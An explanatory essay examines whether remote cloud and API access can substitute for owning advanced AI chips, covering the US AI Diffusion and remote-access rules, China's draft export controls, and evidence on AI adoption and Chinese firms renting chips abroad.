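# Whether foreign cloud and API access can substitute for domestic AI compute

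## The claim that remote access can stand in for chips

Remote access to AI means using, over a network, AI models or chips in someone else's data centre. Most people who use AI use it this way. When a clerk in Nairobi types a question into a chatbot, specialised chips in a data centre, very often in another country, compute the answer.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some researchers have proposed wider restrictions for safety as well as security reasons. People who defend such measures often add that excluded states (countries that others bar from buying advanced AI chips, or limit in how many they can buy) lose little, because their firms, hospitals and ministries can still use AI over the internet from foreign providers. This claim implies that chip restrictions are a fairly narrow tool. If it is wrong, they harm excluded states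 much more than their supporters acknowledge.

### Chips, models and services

AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, together with the data centres that house them. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and analysts often count them in equivalents of the H100, a GPU made by the US company Nvidia. Training passes enormous amounts of text or other data through a model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions are good. Frontier training, which produces the most capable new models, occupies a very large cluster of chips for months. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Each answer takes very little computation, but demand is continuous, and a country whose offices, clinics and factories rely on AI needs a great deal of compute for inference.

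Training and inference both get their processing power from clusters of advanced chips, according to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI*, a guide to American export rules by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without permission, so the developers of the most valuable models keep the weights private and sell access instead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a developer who offers a model through a product can keep moderating its use, while one who publishes the weights permanently gives up control. Models with published weights are called "open-weight".

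Providers usually sell access to AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For example, a hospital's software sends a patient's letter with an instruction to translate it and a key that identifies the hospital's account. The provider's computers check the key, may screen the request against the provider's rules, run the model on the provider's chips and return the translation. The model's weights stay on the provider's computers. The hospital needs no AI chips of its own, but every request depends on the provider's consent. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell a more basic service, rented compute, which lets customers run their own software remotely on chips in the company's data centre.

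### The narrowness argument

Call the claim that restricting frontier compute leaves ordinary uses of AI untouched the narrowness argument. Its defenders seldom spell it out. In full it needs four premises:

1. The restriction bears only on frontier training.
2. Ordinary economic uses of AI need inference rather than frontier training.
3. An excluded state can buy inference remotely, from providers abroad.
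4. The purchase is lawful, adequate to the use, affordable and lasting.

From these it follows that the excluded state keeps its ordinary uses of AI.

Premise 1 is true of some proposals and only roughly true of others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above set thresholds and let a technical body pause runs that showed worrying signs. Its starting limit is low enough to cover some models that existed at the time, because later models were expected to get more capability out of the same amount of training, so even here "frontier" covers more than the very largest runs. Most actual policy restricts chips rather than training, and a cap on chips also caps domestic inference. People who defend chip caps therefore rely much more on remote access than people who defend a training ban alone,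 since under a pure training ban a country could fill its own data centres and run other people's models in them.

Premise 2 is mostly right. A bank that wants to sort its complaints needs only a finished model. A ministry that wants a model fluent in a minority language may have to train one, or adapt one heavily, and for that it needs compute. For such a case, Pilz and colleagues write the performance *p* that a developer can reach as *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *b* is the number of computing operations available and *f*ₐ stands for the efficiency of the algorithms. The budget *b* depends on the money spent and on how much computation a dollar buys. Algorithms and hardware both become more efficient over time, and the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Under a cap on chips, the excluded state still benefits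 from better algorithms, but cheaper hardware no longer helps it because *b* cannot grow past the cap. Its domestic models therefore improve every year but stay behind those of countries that can buy chips freely.

The lag matters more for some uses than for others. Pilz and colleagues point out that many applications have a performance ceiling; programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress brings little benefit. An excluded state can meet such needs with old models on modest chips. They expect a small lead to bring outsized rewards in trading or law, where one side's model competes against the other's. A brokerage in an excluded state needs a model as good as its foreign rivals have, and if only a foreign provider has one, the brokerage can get it only through remote access.

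Premise 3 is true for much of the world. Foreign providers sell inference in most countries, and Chinese firms have rented chips abroad that they could not import. The argument depends mainly on premise 4. The other three premises could all hold for a country whose law forbids sending patient records abroad, or whose provider stops serving it next year, and the conclusion would still be false. A delivered chip normally keeps working for years, whatever the seller's government later decides, while a remote service works only as long as the provider permits each request. Treating the two as equivalent assumes that this permission will continue.

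Remote access can stand in for chips only if the purchase is lawful, adequate, affordable and lasting. Whether it is lawful depends partly on the buyer's own country, which may have data localization rules (legal duties to store or process certain data inside the country). It also depends partly on foreign legal reach, the power of the provider's home government to demand data from the provider or order it to stop a service, wherever the servers are. Whether the access is adequate depends on its response time, the reliability of the connection, and whether it can carry government and defence work. Whether it is affordable depends on how the provider's price compares with the cost of owning chips. Whether it lasts depends on the risk of cutoff, the loss of a remote service by decision of a government or provider. The June 2026 suspension of models from the US developer Anthropic is a recent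 example. It also depends on whether any supply guarantee can bind a supplier that would prefer to stop.

A purchase has to pass all of these tests at once, which is harder than passing each in turn. A data centre inside the country may satisfy the localization law but remain just as exposed to foreign law. Good service also cannot answer the objection that a country that can use AI only with another's permission has arguably been denied it already, even while the service runs.

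### The American rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, made the fullest official use of the narrowness argument in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion rule. BIS published the rule on 13 January, in the last week of the Biden administration. In the preamble, printed in the Federal Register, it said the rule targeted the most advanced models and large clusters of chips. It also acknowledged that advanced models could widen access to healthcare, education and food.

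The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained shut out. The rest, most of the world, faced caps. A White House fact sheet gave figures for the scheme. The legal text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), confirms these figures, with some important differences.

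The count of eighteen allies is correct, because the annex lists nineteen destinations including the United States. "No restrictions" was slightly overstated, since buyers had to sign a one-time certification, and a company headquartered outside the group could not use the exemption even for a data centre inside it.

According to the fact sheet, orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs needed no licence. The rule itself set the limit per final buyer per calendar year, not per order, so a university could not keep placing exempt orders once it had used up its allowance. That allowance was 26.9 million in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of the combined computing power of a batch of chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, converts this to 1,699 H100s. As the White House said, the allowance did not count towards the national cap.

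The rule sets that cap of about 50,000 GPUs per country at 790 million TPP (total processing performance), which CSIS calculates as 49,901 H100s. The cap covered 2025 to 2027 combined and could double for a government that signed assurances with Washington. Officials would presume approval for licences up to the cap, and BIS announced that they would apply a policy of denial beyond it.

The last figure concerns trusted providers, companies from allied countries that met strict security standards. According to the fact sheet, they could place up to 7% of their global AI capacity "in countries around the world". The rule set 7% as the limit for any single country outside the allied group and 25% as the limit for all such countries together. It also required American companies to keep at least half of their capacity in the United States. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial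 Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these chips did not count against the host country's allocation.

The narrowness argument entered the law through that exemption. A country that had reached its cap of 50,000 chips could still get more inference from an American company's data centre on its own soil. Its own companies could apply for a national version of trusted status, worth up to about 320,000 GPUs each by the end of 2027. Even these larger allowances stayed one generation behind the total computing power that BIS thought necessary to train the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

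The White House said openly that the national cap would keep American technology available to foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses, and that trusted status would let companies expand abroad while "keeping frontier training at home". It applied the same reasoning to adversaries, which were not to train advanced systems on American chips but would keep access for general purposes "from telecommunications to banking".

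BIS addressed remote access in its conditions for trusted data centres. API access and compute rented for inference "are not prohibited", and would be prohibited only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States. A trusted provider needed authorisation to train a controlled frontier model for a customer from outside the allied group, but it could fine-tune one (adjust a finished model with further training) if this took no more than a quarter of the original training computation. These conditions put premises 1 to 3 in legal form. Support for the fourth is much weaker, because the conditions don't cover price and their assurance about future access depends on what the US government decides for its own territory, over which an excluded state has no say.

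Analysts disagreed about how much the middle group stood to lose. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) expected limited effects for most nations, because the rule mainly affected the few with the ambition and means to build major AI data centres, while the others could still benefit from most of the AI value chain. CSIS thought this understated the damage to countries such as Malaysia, which was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. It also objected to the reasoning, because forbidding a country to try is different from telling it that it was never going to win.

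CSIS also calculated that the cap of 50,000 H100s equals about 22,000 B200s or about 13,000 GB300s, which are newer Nvidia chips. The country's permitted computing power would have stayed the same whichever chips it bought, but its share of a fast-growing world total would have shrunk, along with the range of current models it could run at scale on its own machines. Its dependence on remote supply would therefore have grown each year without any change in the rule.

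The Carnegie Endowment analysis describes the rule as an effort to use AI exports as leverage for extracting geopolitical and technological concessions, with American cloud providers as gatekeepers. Access works as leverage only if the supplier can withhold it, which casts some doubt on the reassurance that most countries would keep the benefits.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to a Morrison Foerster update. The caps were never enforced, so the episode provides no evidence on whether foreign services would have filled the gap. It does show how fast terms can change, since the most detailed official account of who could buy what lasted four months. The Commerce Department has since denied that it would bring the rule back, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms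 harsh new AI export rules*. The same report describes recent chip licences for the United Arab Emirates that required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own.

### China's draft and the "NPT for AI"

China has since proposed a similar distinction in its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's control list, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that exports of 14 would be banned and exports of 26 restricted. The banned items include core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence. The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology.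 The commerce ministry said they would not cover access through APIs, websites, apps or online software services, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access to it.

The exemption is good for foreign users of Chinese models and would let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad, but it does not guarantee their customers continued access. In July 2026, three months before the draft exempted services, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and exporters have had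 to register certain overseas transfers since the day it was published.

The United States and China have both exempted the forms of access that leave the weights and chips with the provider. This is sensible for a government worried about losing control of a technology, but it also means that the access most likely to escape export controls is the easiest to withdraw.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. Belfield argued that members would not need to worry much about stockpiles, because each generation of chips goes out of date within a few years. He also stressed that the agreement would be narrow,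 citing an estimate that such chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. This is weak evidence of narrowness, because a count of chips doesn't measure how many hospitals and banks depend on the models that run on them.

Belfield described two ways countries might use a frontier model they had not trained. In the first, a central project keeps the weights and gives users API access directly, which reduces the risk of theft or misuse. In the second, the project sends the weights securely to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which adapts the model to local needs and sells API access there. He compared this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations abroad, and thought it might improve efficiency and response time. Inspectors would have to monitor the licensed entities to prevent copying of the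 weights and some kinds of dangerous fine-tuning.

Both routes come from a separate proposal in the same paper, for a joint frontier project between the United States and its allies. They are for participating countries, although people cite them as an answer for excluded states. Belfield offered no such access to states outside the chip agreement. He wrote that members could withhold advanced chips, "and thus the most powerful AI systems", from a state that set itself up as an unregulated haven for compute. On that view, withholding chips is meant to withhold the best AI too, which is the opposite of the narrowness argument.

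### Six forms of access

"Remote access" covers arrangements that give users quite different things. An in-country region is a data centre inside the customer's country that a foreign provider owns or operates. An air-gapped system is a set of computers with no connection to outside networks, usually used for secret work. The last column of the table leaves out the user's own government, which can block any of the six arrangements.

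| Form | What the user can do | Who holds the weights | Where the chips stand | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Ask questions and upload files through a website or phone app | The provider | The provider's data centres, usually abroad | The provider or its home government |
| API | Build the model into the user's own software and services | The provider | Data centres of the provider or its cloud partner, usually abroad | The provider, its cloud partner or their home governments |
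| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model with the user's own examples, then call the adapted version | The provider, including the adapted version | As for an API | As for an API; the adapted version goes too |
| Rented compute | Run open-weight or home-made models, and train models within legal limits | The user, on the cloud company's machines | The cloud company's data centre, usually abroad | The cloud company, its home government or the government where the data centre stands |
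| In-country region | Use an API or rented compute while data stay in the country | The provider for its own models, the user for others | Inside the user's country | The provider, or its home government by an order to the provider |
| Air-gapped installation | Run a model on isolated machines, for secret or critical work | A copy sits on site, under the supplier's licence if the model is not open-weight | On the user's premises or a secure site in the country | Nobody from a distance, as a rule; the supplier can withhold updates, repairs and licence renewals |

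If the service ends, a company that fine-tuned a provider's model through an API loses the adapted model, because the weights stay with the provider. A company that runs an open-weight model on rented chips can keep a copy in its own country and resume on other machines if it can find some.

In principle, a supplier could keep some control even over chips on the buyer's premises. Belfield considered hardware features for future export controls, including a component that needs a regularly renewed, cryptographically signed certificate from an outside party. Without it, the chip would slow down or stop. The buyer would own the hardware but still depend on permission to use it fully, and an isolated installation would need some way to bring the certificates in.

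In-country regions and air-gapped installations both put advanced chips inside the excluded state, so they can substitute for buying chips only if the restriction lets those chips in. The Diffusion rule would readily have allowed in-country regions run by trusted providers, whose chips did not count towards the national cap. A ministry that wanted its own air-gapped system would have had to keep it within the yearly allowance of 1,700 GPUs or apply for a licence under the cap. It could then have run any open-weight model on the system. However, the rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the best open-weight models had caught up with them, and officials would have presumed against a licence for any holder from outside the allied group. A company from an allied country could have kept such weights in a secured facility in the ministry's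 country, but the ministry could not have expected to hold them itself.

China's draft would have a comparable effect on the supply of Chinese models. Installing a model that contains restricted technology in a foreign customer's data centre would count as overseas deployment and fall under the controls, though Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad would get simplified licensing.

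A country under a complete ban on advanced chips cannot use either of the two in-country forms. It can still use apps, APIs, fine-tuning and rented compute, but these all run on chips abroad, and someone outside the country can cut off any of them.

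## How far remote access has replaced domestic compute so far

Most countries were using AI remotely before anyone offered remote access as compensation for chip restrictions, so there is already evidence for judging the narrowness argument. People all over the world rely on chatbots and other AI services that run in foreign data centres. Chinese AI companies have also used remote access to build new models, renting the best American chips abroad because they could not buy them.

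### Where the chips are

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map the chips that anyone can rent. It covers six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. These companies divide their data centres into regions, each a cluster of linked sites near a named city, and customers choose the region in which their software will run. In October 2023 the researchers used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to list every region and record which of five types of Nvidia GPU it offered, if any. They also interviewed ten experts from policy, research and the cloud companies, partly to check the results.

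Researchers counted 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Only 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered GPUs, and almost half of these were in China (27) and the United States (22). China's chips were older. Most of its GPU regions offered the V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017, and none offered the H100, then the newest. Only nine regions had the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

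Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three classes. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries host chips more useful for running trained models, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud GPUs. If a country needs A100s, released in 2020, or better chips to count as North, their table puts 17 countries in the North and 13 in the South. The names are a little misleading, since India falls in the North, Switzerland and Taiwan in the South, and Norway, Spain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose cloud regions had no GPUs, in the Desert.

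The census gives a region with a few dozen GPUs the same weight as one with many thousands, because the companies keep the quantities secret. It also leaves out Google's own AI chips and the private clusters of companies such as Meta. The interviewees thought American regions held more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, so compute was probably more concentrated in the United States than the count indicates.

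It is also three years old, and much has been built since. A later count by the Oxford group, which The New York Times published in June 2025, found AI data centres in 32 countries. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but most countries still had none at that point.

Export controls explain why China's chips were old, but not why most other countries also had old chips or none, since nearly all of them were free to buy the newest in 2023. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips go first to the markets where Nvidia's distribution is strongest, and that early demand there draws in more capacity. A cap on chips would therefore have removed an option that most countries had not yet used. This supports the narrowness argument in the short run, but offers little evidence about countries that were planning to build.

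### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of generative AI use across countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code on request) during a given period. Microsoft starts with anonymised usage data from its own platforms and adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the world figure at 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's next report.

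The UAE has the highest rate of AI use in the world. Its share reached 73.3% in the second quarter, according to a summary of the same report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The country was a Compute Desert in 2023, but it makes a poor test case for remote access because it has since become one of the most ambitious builders of AI data centres.

The table below compares some more typical countries. The GPU columns come from the 2023 census. The last column shows use in the first quarter of 2026, with figures from IT之家 for Japan, InfoQuest for Thailand and Microsoft for the others.

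| Country | Cloud regions with GPUs, October 2023 | Best GPU on offer | Share of working-age people using AI, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0 (one region without GPUs) | None | 48.6% |
| New Zealand | 0 (no region) | None | 43.0% |
| Qatar | 0 (two regions without GPUs) | None | 41.8% |
| Thailand | 2 | V100 | 12.4% |
| Japan | 4 | A100 | 22.5% |
| United States | 22 | H100 | 31.3% |

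Norway, New Zealand and Qatar had no public cloud GPUs in the census, yet a larger share of their people use AI than in the United States, which had the most advanced chips in the world. Thailand had little compute and has low use, while Japan had a good deal of compute and has only moderate use. Some of these countries have gained capacity since the census. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, have opened cloud regions in New Zealand. But people in Norway, New Zealand and Qatar took up AI in large numbers without their countries first building anything close to American capacity.

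Six countries are easy to pick selectively, and comparing the census with Microsoft's whole top 25 for that quarter gives a less clear result. Thirteen of the 17 Compute North countries appear in the top 25. Ten Compute Desert countries do too, but they come from a much larger group, since Microsoft's latest ranking covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). A country that hosted good chips in 2023 is therefore much more likely to be a heavy user of AI today, and these numbers alone could support the argument that domestic compute matters a great deal.

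### Income, connectivity and language

Among the economies in the census, income explains heavy use better than GPUs do. All 25 economies on the list are rich, including the ten from the Compute Desert: the UAE, Norway, Spain, New Zealand, Qatar, Belgium, Austria, Hungary, Denmark and Poland. The only two Compute South economies on the list, Switzerland and Taiwan, are also rich. The eleven Compute South economies that missed it are mostly middle-income, such as Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Thailand. Rich countries also attract data centres, so chips and use would be correlated even if chips had no effect on use.

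Internet access accounts for a large part of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. Microsoft reports that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 15.4% in the Global South. About 90% of people in the North are online, against about 66% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and the same share of its online population used AI as now, use there would rise to about 21%, closing nearly half the gap. The gap in digital skills is similar to the gap in internet access (70% against 48%), and the gap in access to electricity is smaller (98% against 89%).

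This calculation is partly circular, because Microsoft already uses internet access to scale its estimates. The adjustment is reasonable, since people who are offline can't use a chatbot, but it means the figures aren't independent proof that connectivity drives use. Microsoft attributes the divide to electricity, connectivity and skills. It has a commercial interest in the view that countries mainly need to get online and learn to use AI, because it sells the services they would then buy.

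Language helps explain why a country such as Japan, which is rich, well connected and supplied with chips, did not make the top 25. On a standard test of general knowledge, the early OpenAI model GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. GPT-4o, a later model, narrowed the gap to nine points, and on a harder version of the test GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Use in Japan has grown by about a third since the first half of 2025. In South Korea, use rose by about five percentage points in late 2025, which Microsoft links to the release of GPT-5, a model much better at Korean. The Korean share has since reached 40.6%, according to IT之家.

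Both countries had GPU regions well before these increases. The increases seem to have come from improvements to a foreign model that people could already access, although Microsoft says only that language "appears" to be a key driver, and new government policies and better image tools arrived over the same period. If Microsoft is right, remote access gave these countries the improved model as soon as its developer released it. A domestic data centre would not have improved results in Korean unless someone had also trained a model that handled the language well.

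Public policy also plays some part. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the leading countries' position to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government adoption. Digital infrastructure can include data centres, so this explanation overlaps with the one about chips.

### Limits of the comparison

A country's rank is based on how many people used AI at least once in the period, so someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as an engineer who works with an AI coding tool all day. The figures also do not show whether hospitals, banks or ministries have built AI into their own systems, where data rules, reliability and the risk of cutoff matter most. Norway's 48.6% shows that a country can have very widespread personal use without much compute of its own, but it is not evidence that Norway could run its public services that way.

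A more serious problem for the narrowness argument is that almost none of the countries with high use was an excluded state. New Zealand and Norway are close partners of the United States, could buy chips, and faced no restriction on the services they used. Their experience shows how well remote access works when the supplier is willing to provide it. An excluded state is by definition one that the supplier distrusts at least somewhat, so its access is likely to be worse.

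The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Microsoft's list of the 15 economies where the share of AI users grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Eleven of them, including Mongolia, Laos, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, had no cloud region from any of the six companies in 2023. Three of the eleven, Iran, Belarus and Russia, are under US arms embargoes and cannot import advanced American chips without a licence. The share of AI users grew by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia.

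These figures suggest that ordinary use can spread even in a country cut off from the best chips, but they are among the least reliable in the data. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats Microsoft's warning that its coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Growth rates can also look impressive when few people used AI to begin with. The figures don't show whose models people used, either. If much of the growth came from Chinese or Russian services, it would show only that an excluded state can turn to another supplier, not that it can rely on the one that excluded it.

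The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is still widening, from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026 and 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. Remote access was available in most of these countries throughout this period, so it has not been enough to equalise use. Chips alone probably wouldn't have been enough either, since in a country where a third of the people are offline, a GPU cluster would not connect them.

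Overall, the evidence supports the narrowness argument for personal and light office use in countries on good terms with their suppliers. There is little evidence either way for heavier uses or for countries on worse terms with their suppliers.

### Renting chips to build models

Developing a model takes much more compute, and here the evidence comes from companies that were actually excluded. From about 2023, several Chinese firms that could not buy the best Nvidia chips rented them from non-Chinese owners in other Asian countries.

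The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a data centre in Indonesia. The chips belonged to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in data centres in Southeast Asia. It also reported that Tencent had secured access to about 15,000 B200s, the main Blackwell chip, through the Japanese company Datasection.

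In a single contract, Tencent arranged to rent about two-thirds as much compute as the AI Diffusion rule would have allowed a typical middle-group country over three years. The rule would have shut China out altogether and capped a typical middle-group country at the equivalent of about 22,000 B200s over that period.

Training works well on a rented overseas cluster. A developer copies its code and data to the cluster, starts the run and monitors it from home. A delay of a fraction of a second between Shanghai and Jakarta does not matter, because no user is waiting for an answer. When the run ends, the developer can copy the model's weights to China and run them on whatever chips it has there. If the cloud provider later ends the contract, the developer keeps the finished model but loses the means to train its next one.

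Renting compute worked technically and commercially, and while it was allowed, it came close to fully replacing owned chips for developing competitive models. Large companies with a choice of suppliers are unlikely to have signed contracts of this size for clusters that could not do the job.

### Why American law treated renting as a service

American export controls developed to regulate the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. Shipping a controlled machine abroad is an export, and so is sending controlled code to a foreigner. A customer in China who rents a chip in Malaysia or Japan sends it instructions and receives results, but the chip stays with its owner.

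In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from an American law firm. BIS took the same approach to software. An American company could let foreigners use a controlled program on its own server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

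BIS took the position that using chips remotely requires no export licence long before large language models existed, when cloud computing mostly meant storage, websites and scientific calculation. The position became important after October 2022, because export controls restricted buying advanced chips but not renting them. BIS required a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company operated. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy a rack of H100s, but not to rent the same rack from a Singaporean company.

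Supporters of the old position could say that a rented chip is easier to control than a sold one, because the owner knows who the customer is and can end the service at any time. Opponents replied that the controls were meant to keep Chinese developers from training powerful models, and that a model trained in Johor is just as powerful as one trained in Beijing. Both claims are correct, and the two sides disagree about whether the supplier would ever use the control that renting gives it.

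In May 2025 BIS moved slightly towards the opponents' position, warning that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a customer from an arms-embargoed country would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training models for ordinary commercial use remained lawful.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the main export-control statute to let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of a controlled item in much the same way as its export. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The margin showed that almost no House members still defended treating renting differently from buying.

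### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then achieved much of the same result by regulation. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and also formally repealed the Diffusion rule.

The new rule requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other arms-embargoed place. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. BIS will decide applications case by case. Wiley judges that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

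"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, a measure of combined computing power that the Diffusion rule also used, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia was about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's contract was about 45 times.

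Several provisions make the limit hard to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer across linked sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad. For example, a data centre in Thailand that bought its GPUs for local customers needs a licence to start renting a large number of them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

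The legality of past rentals is now in some doubt too. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS made significant but contestable assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Providers and customers had relied on an official interpretation more than 15 years old. Buyers of remote access therefore have to consider that a supplier's government may change its view of whether past rentals were lawful, as well as its rules for future ones.

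Chinese companies can still rent enough compute below the threshold of 760 H100s to train small models or adapt existing ones, but not to train models near the frontier. If each chip sustained 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion rule began to control models.

The rule applies equally to training and inference, so it only partly fits the narrowness argument, which expects restrictions to fall on frontier training. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent access to computing power on a scale suitable for "training or running" advanced models. With one exception, the rule applies regardless of what the computing power is for. A Chinese company that rented 2,000 H100s abroad would cross the threshold whether it used them for training or to run a translation service or a medical assistant.

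The exception is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to decide what to show each user. BIS explained that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The same is true of many other ordinary uses, such as sorting insurance claims or answering customers' questions, but BIS did not exempt them. For companies from embargoed countries, the first premise of the narrowness argument no longer holds for rented compute, because the restriction covers any large use except recommendation.

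The rule also affected countries involved only as hosts of data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS saw an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting duties. An Indonesian telecoms company that wants chips for Indonesian customers must therefore wait for an American licensing decision, while an American cloud company can bring the same chips into Indonesia without a licence. Either company's chips would add to the compute in Indonesia, but only the telecoms company's would be Indonesian-owned.

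BIS added that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and listed possible consequences, including import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules. A host government now has strong reasons to discourage large Chinese tenants, even if it disagrees with the policy.

The market seems to have reacted quickly. When The Business Times published *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a week after the rule took effect, Asian data centres were reportedly approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300, another Blackwell chip, had fallen by 7% since the end of October. This may be a coincidence, since rental prices move for many reasons, but a loss of Chinese tenants would also push them down.

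### What Chinese developers stand to lose

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Business Times.

This is the most concrete estimate so far of how much remote access has helped a developer in an excluded state. If the pace of releases depended only on compute, a doubling of the time between releases would mean that about half of Moonshot's useful compute was abroad. This inference is crude because researchers, data and better algorithms also affect the pace. The estimate is also a forecast from anonymous sources, and Moonshot could benefit from sympathy in Beijing or from looking less dangerous in Washington. It assumes a total loss of access, whereas the rule allows small rentals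 and leaves room for licences.

Still, the estimate is plausible, and it suggests that foreign compute was important to Moonshot but not indispensable. Moonshot expects to keep releasing models without it, but a company that takes a year to do what used to take six months will fall steadily behind competitors that keep their pace.

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is already behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026. One of the people who spoke to The Business Times said that the new limits on computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The same person also attributed the delay to OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. It is not yet clear how much of the delay comes from the chip rule.

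Distillation also depends on remote access, because the answers come from models on someone else's computers. Chinese developers were therefore using remote access to both foreign chips and foreign models. Within a short time, American companies tightened access to their models to protect their products, and the US government tightened access to chips on security grounds. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two together as a sudden threat to methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

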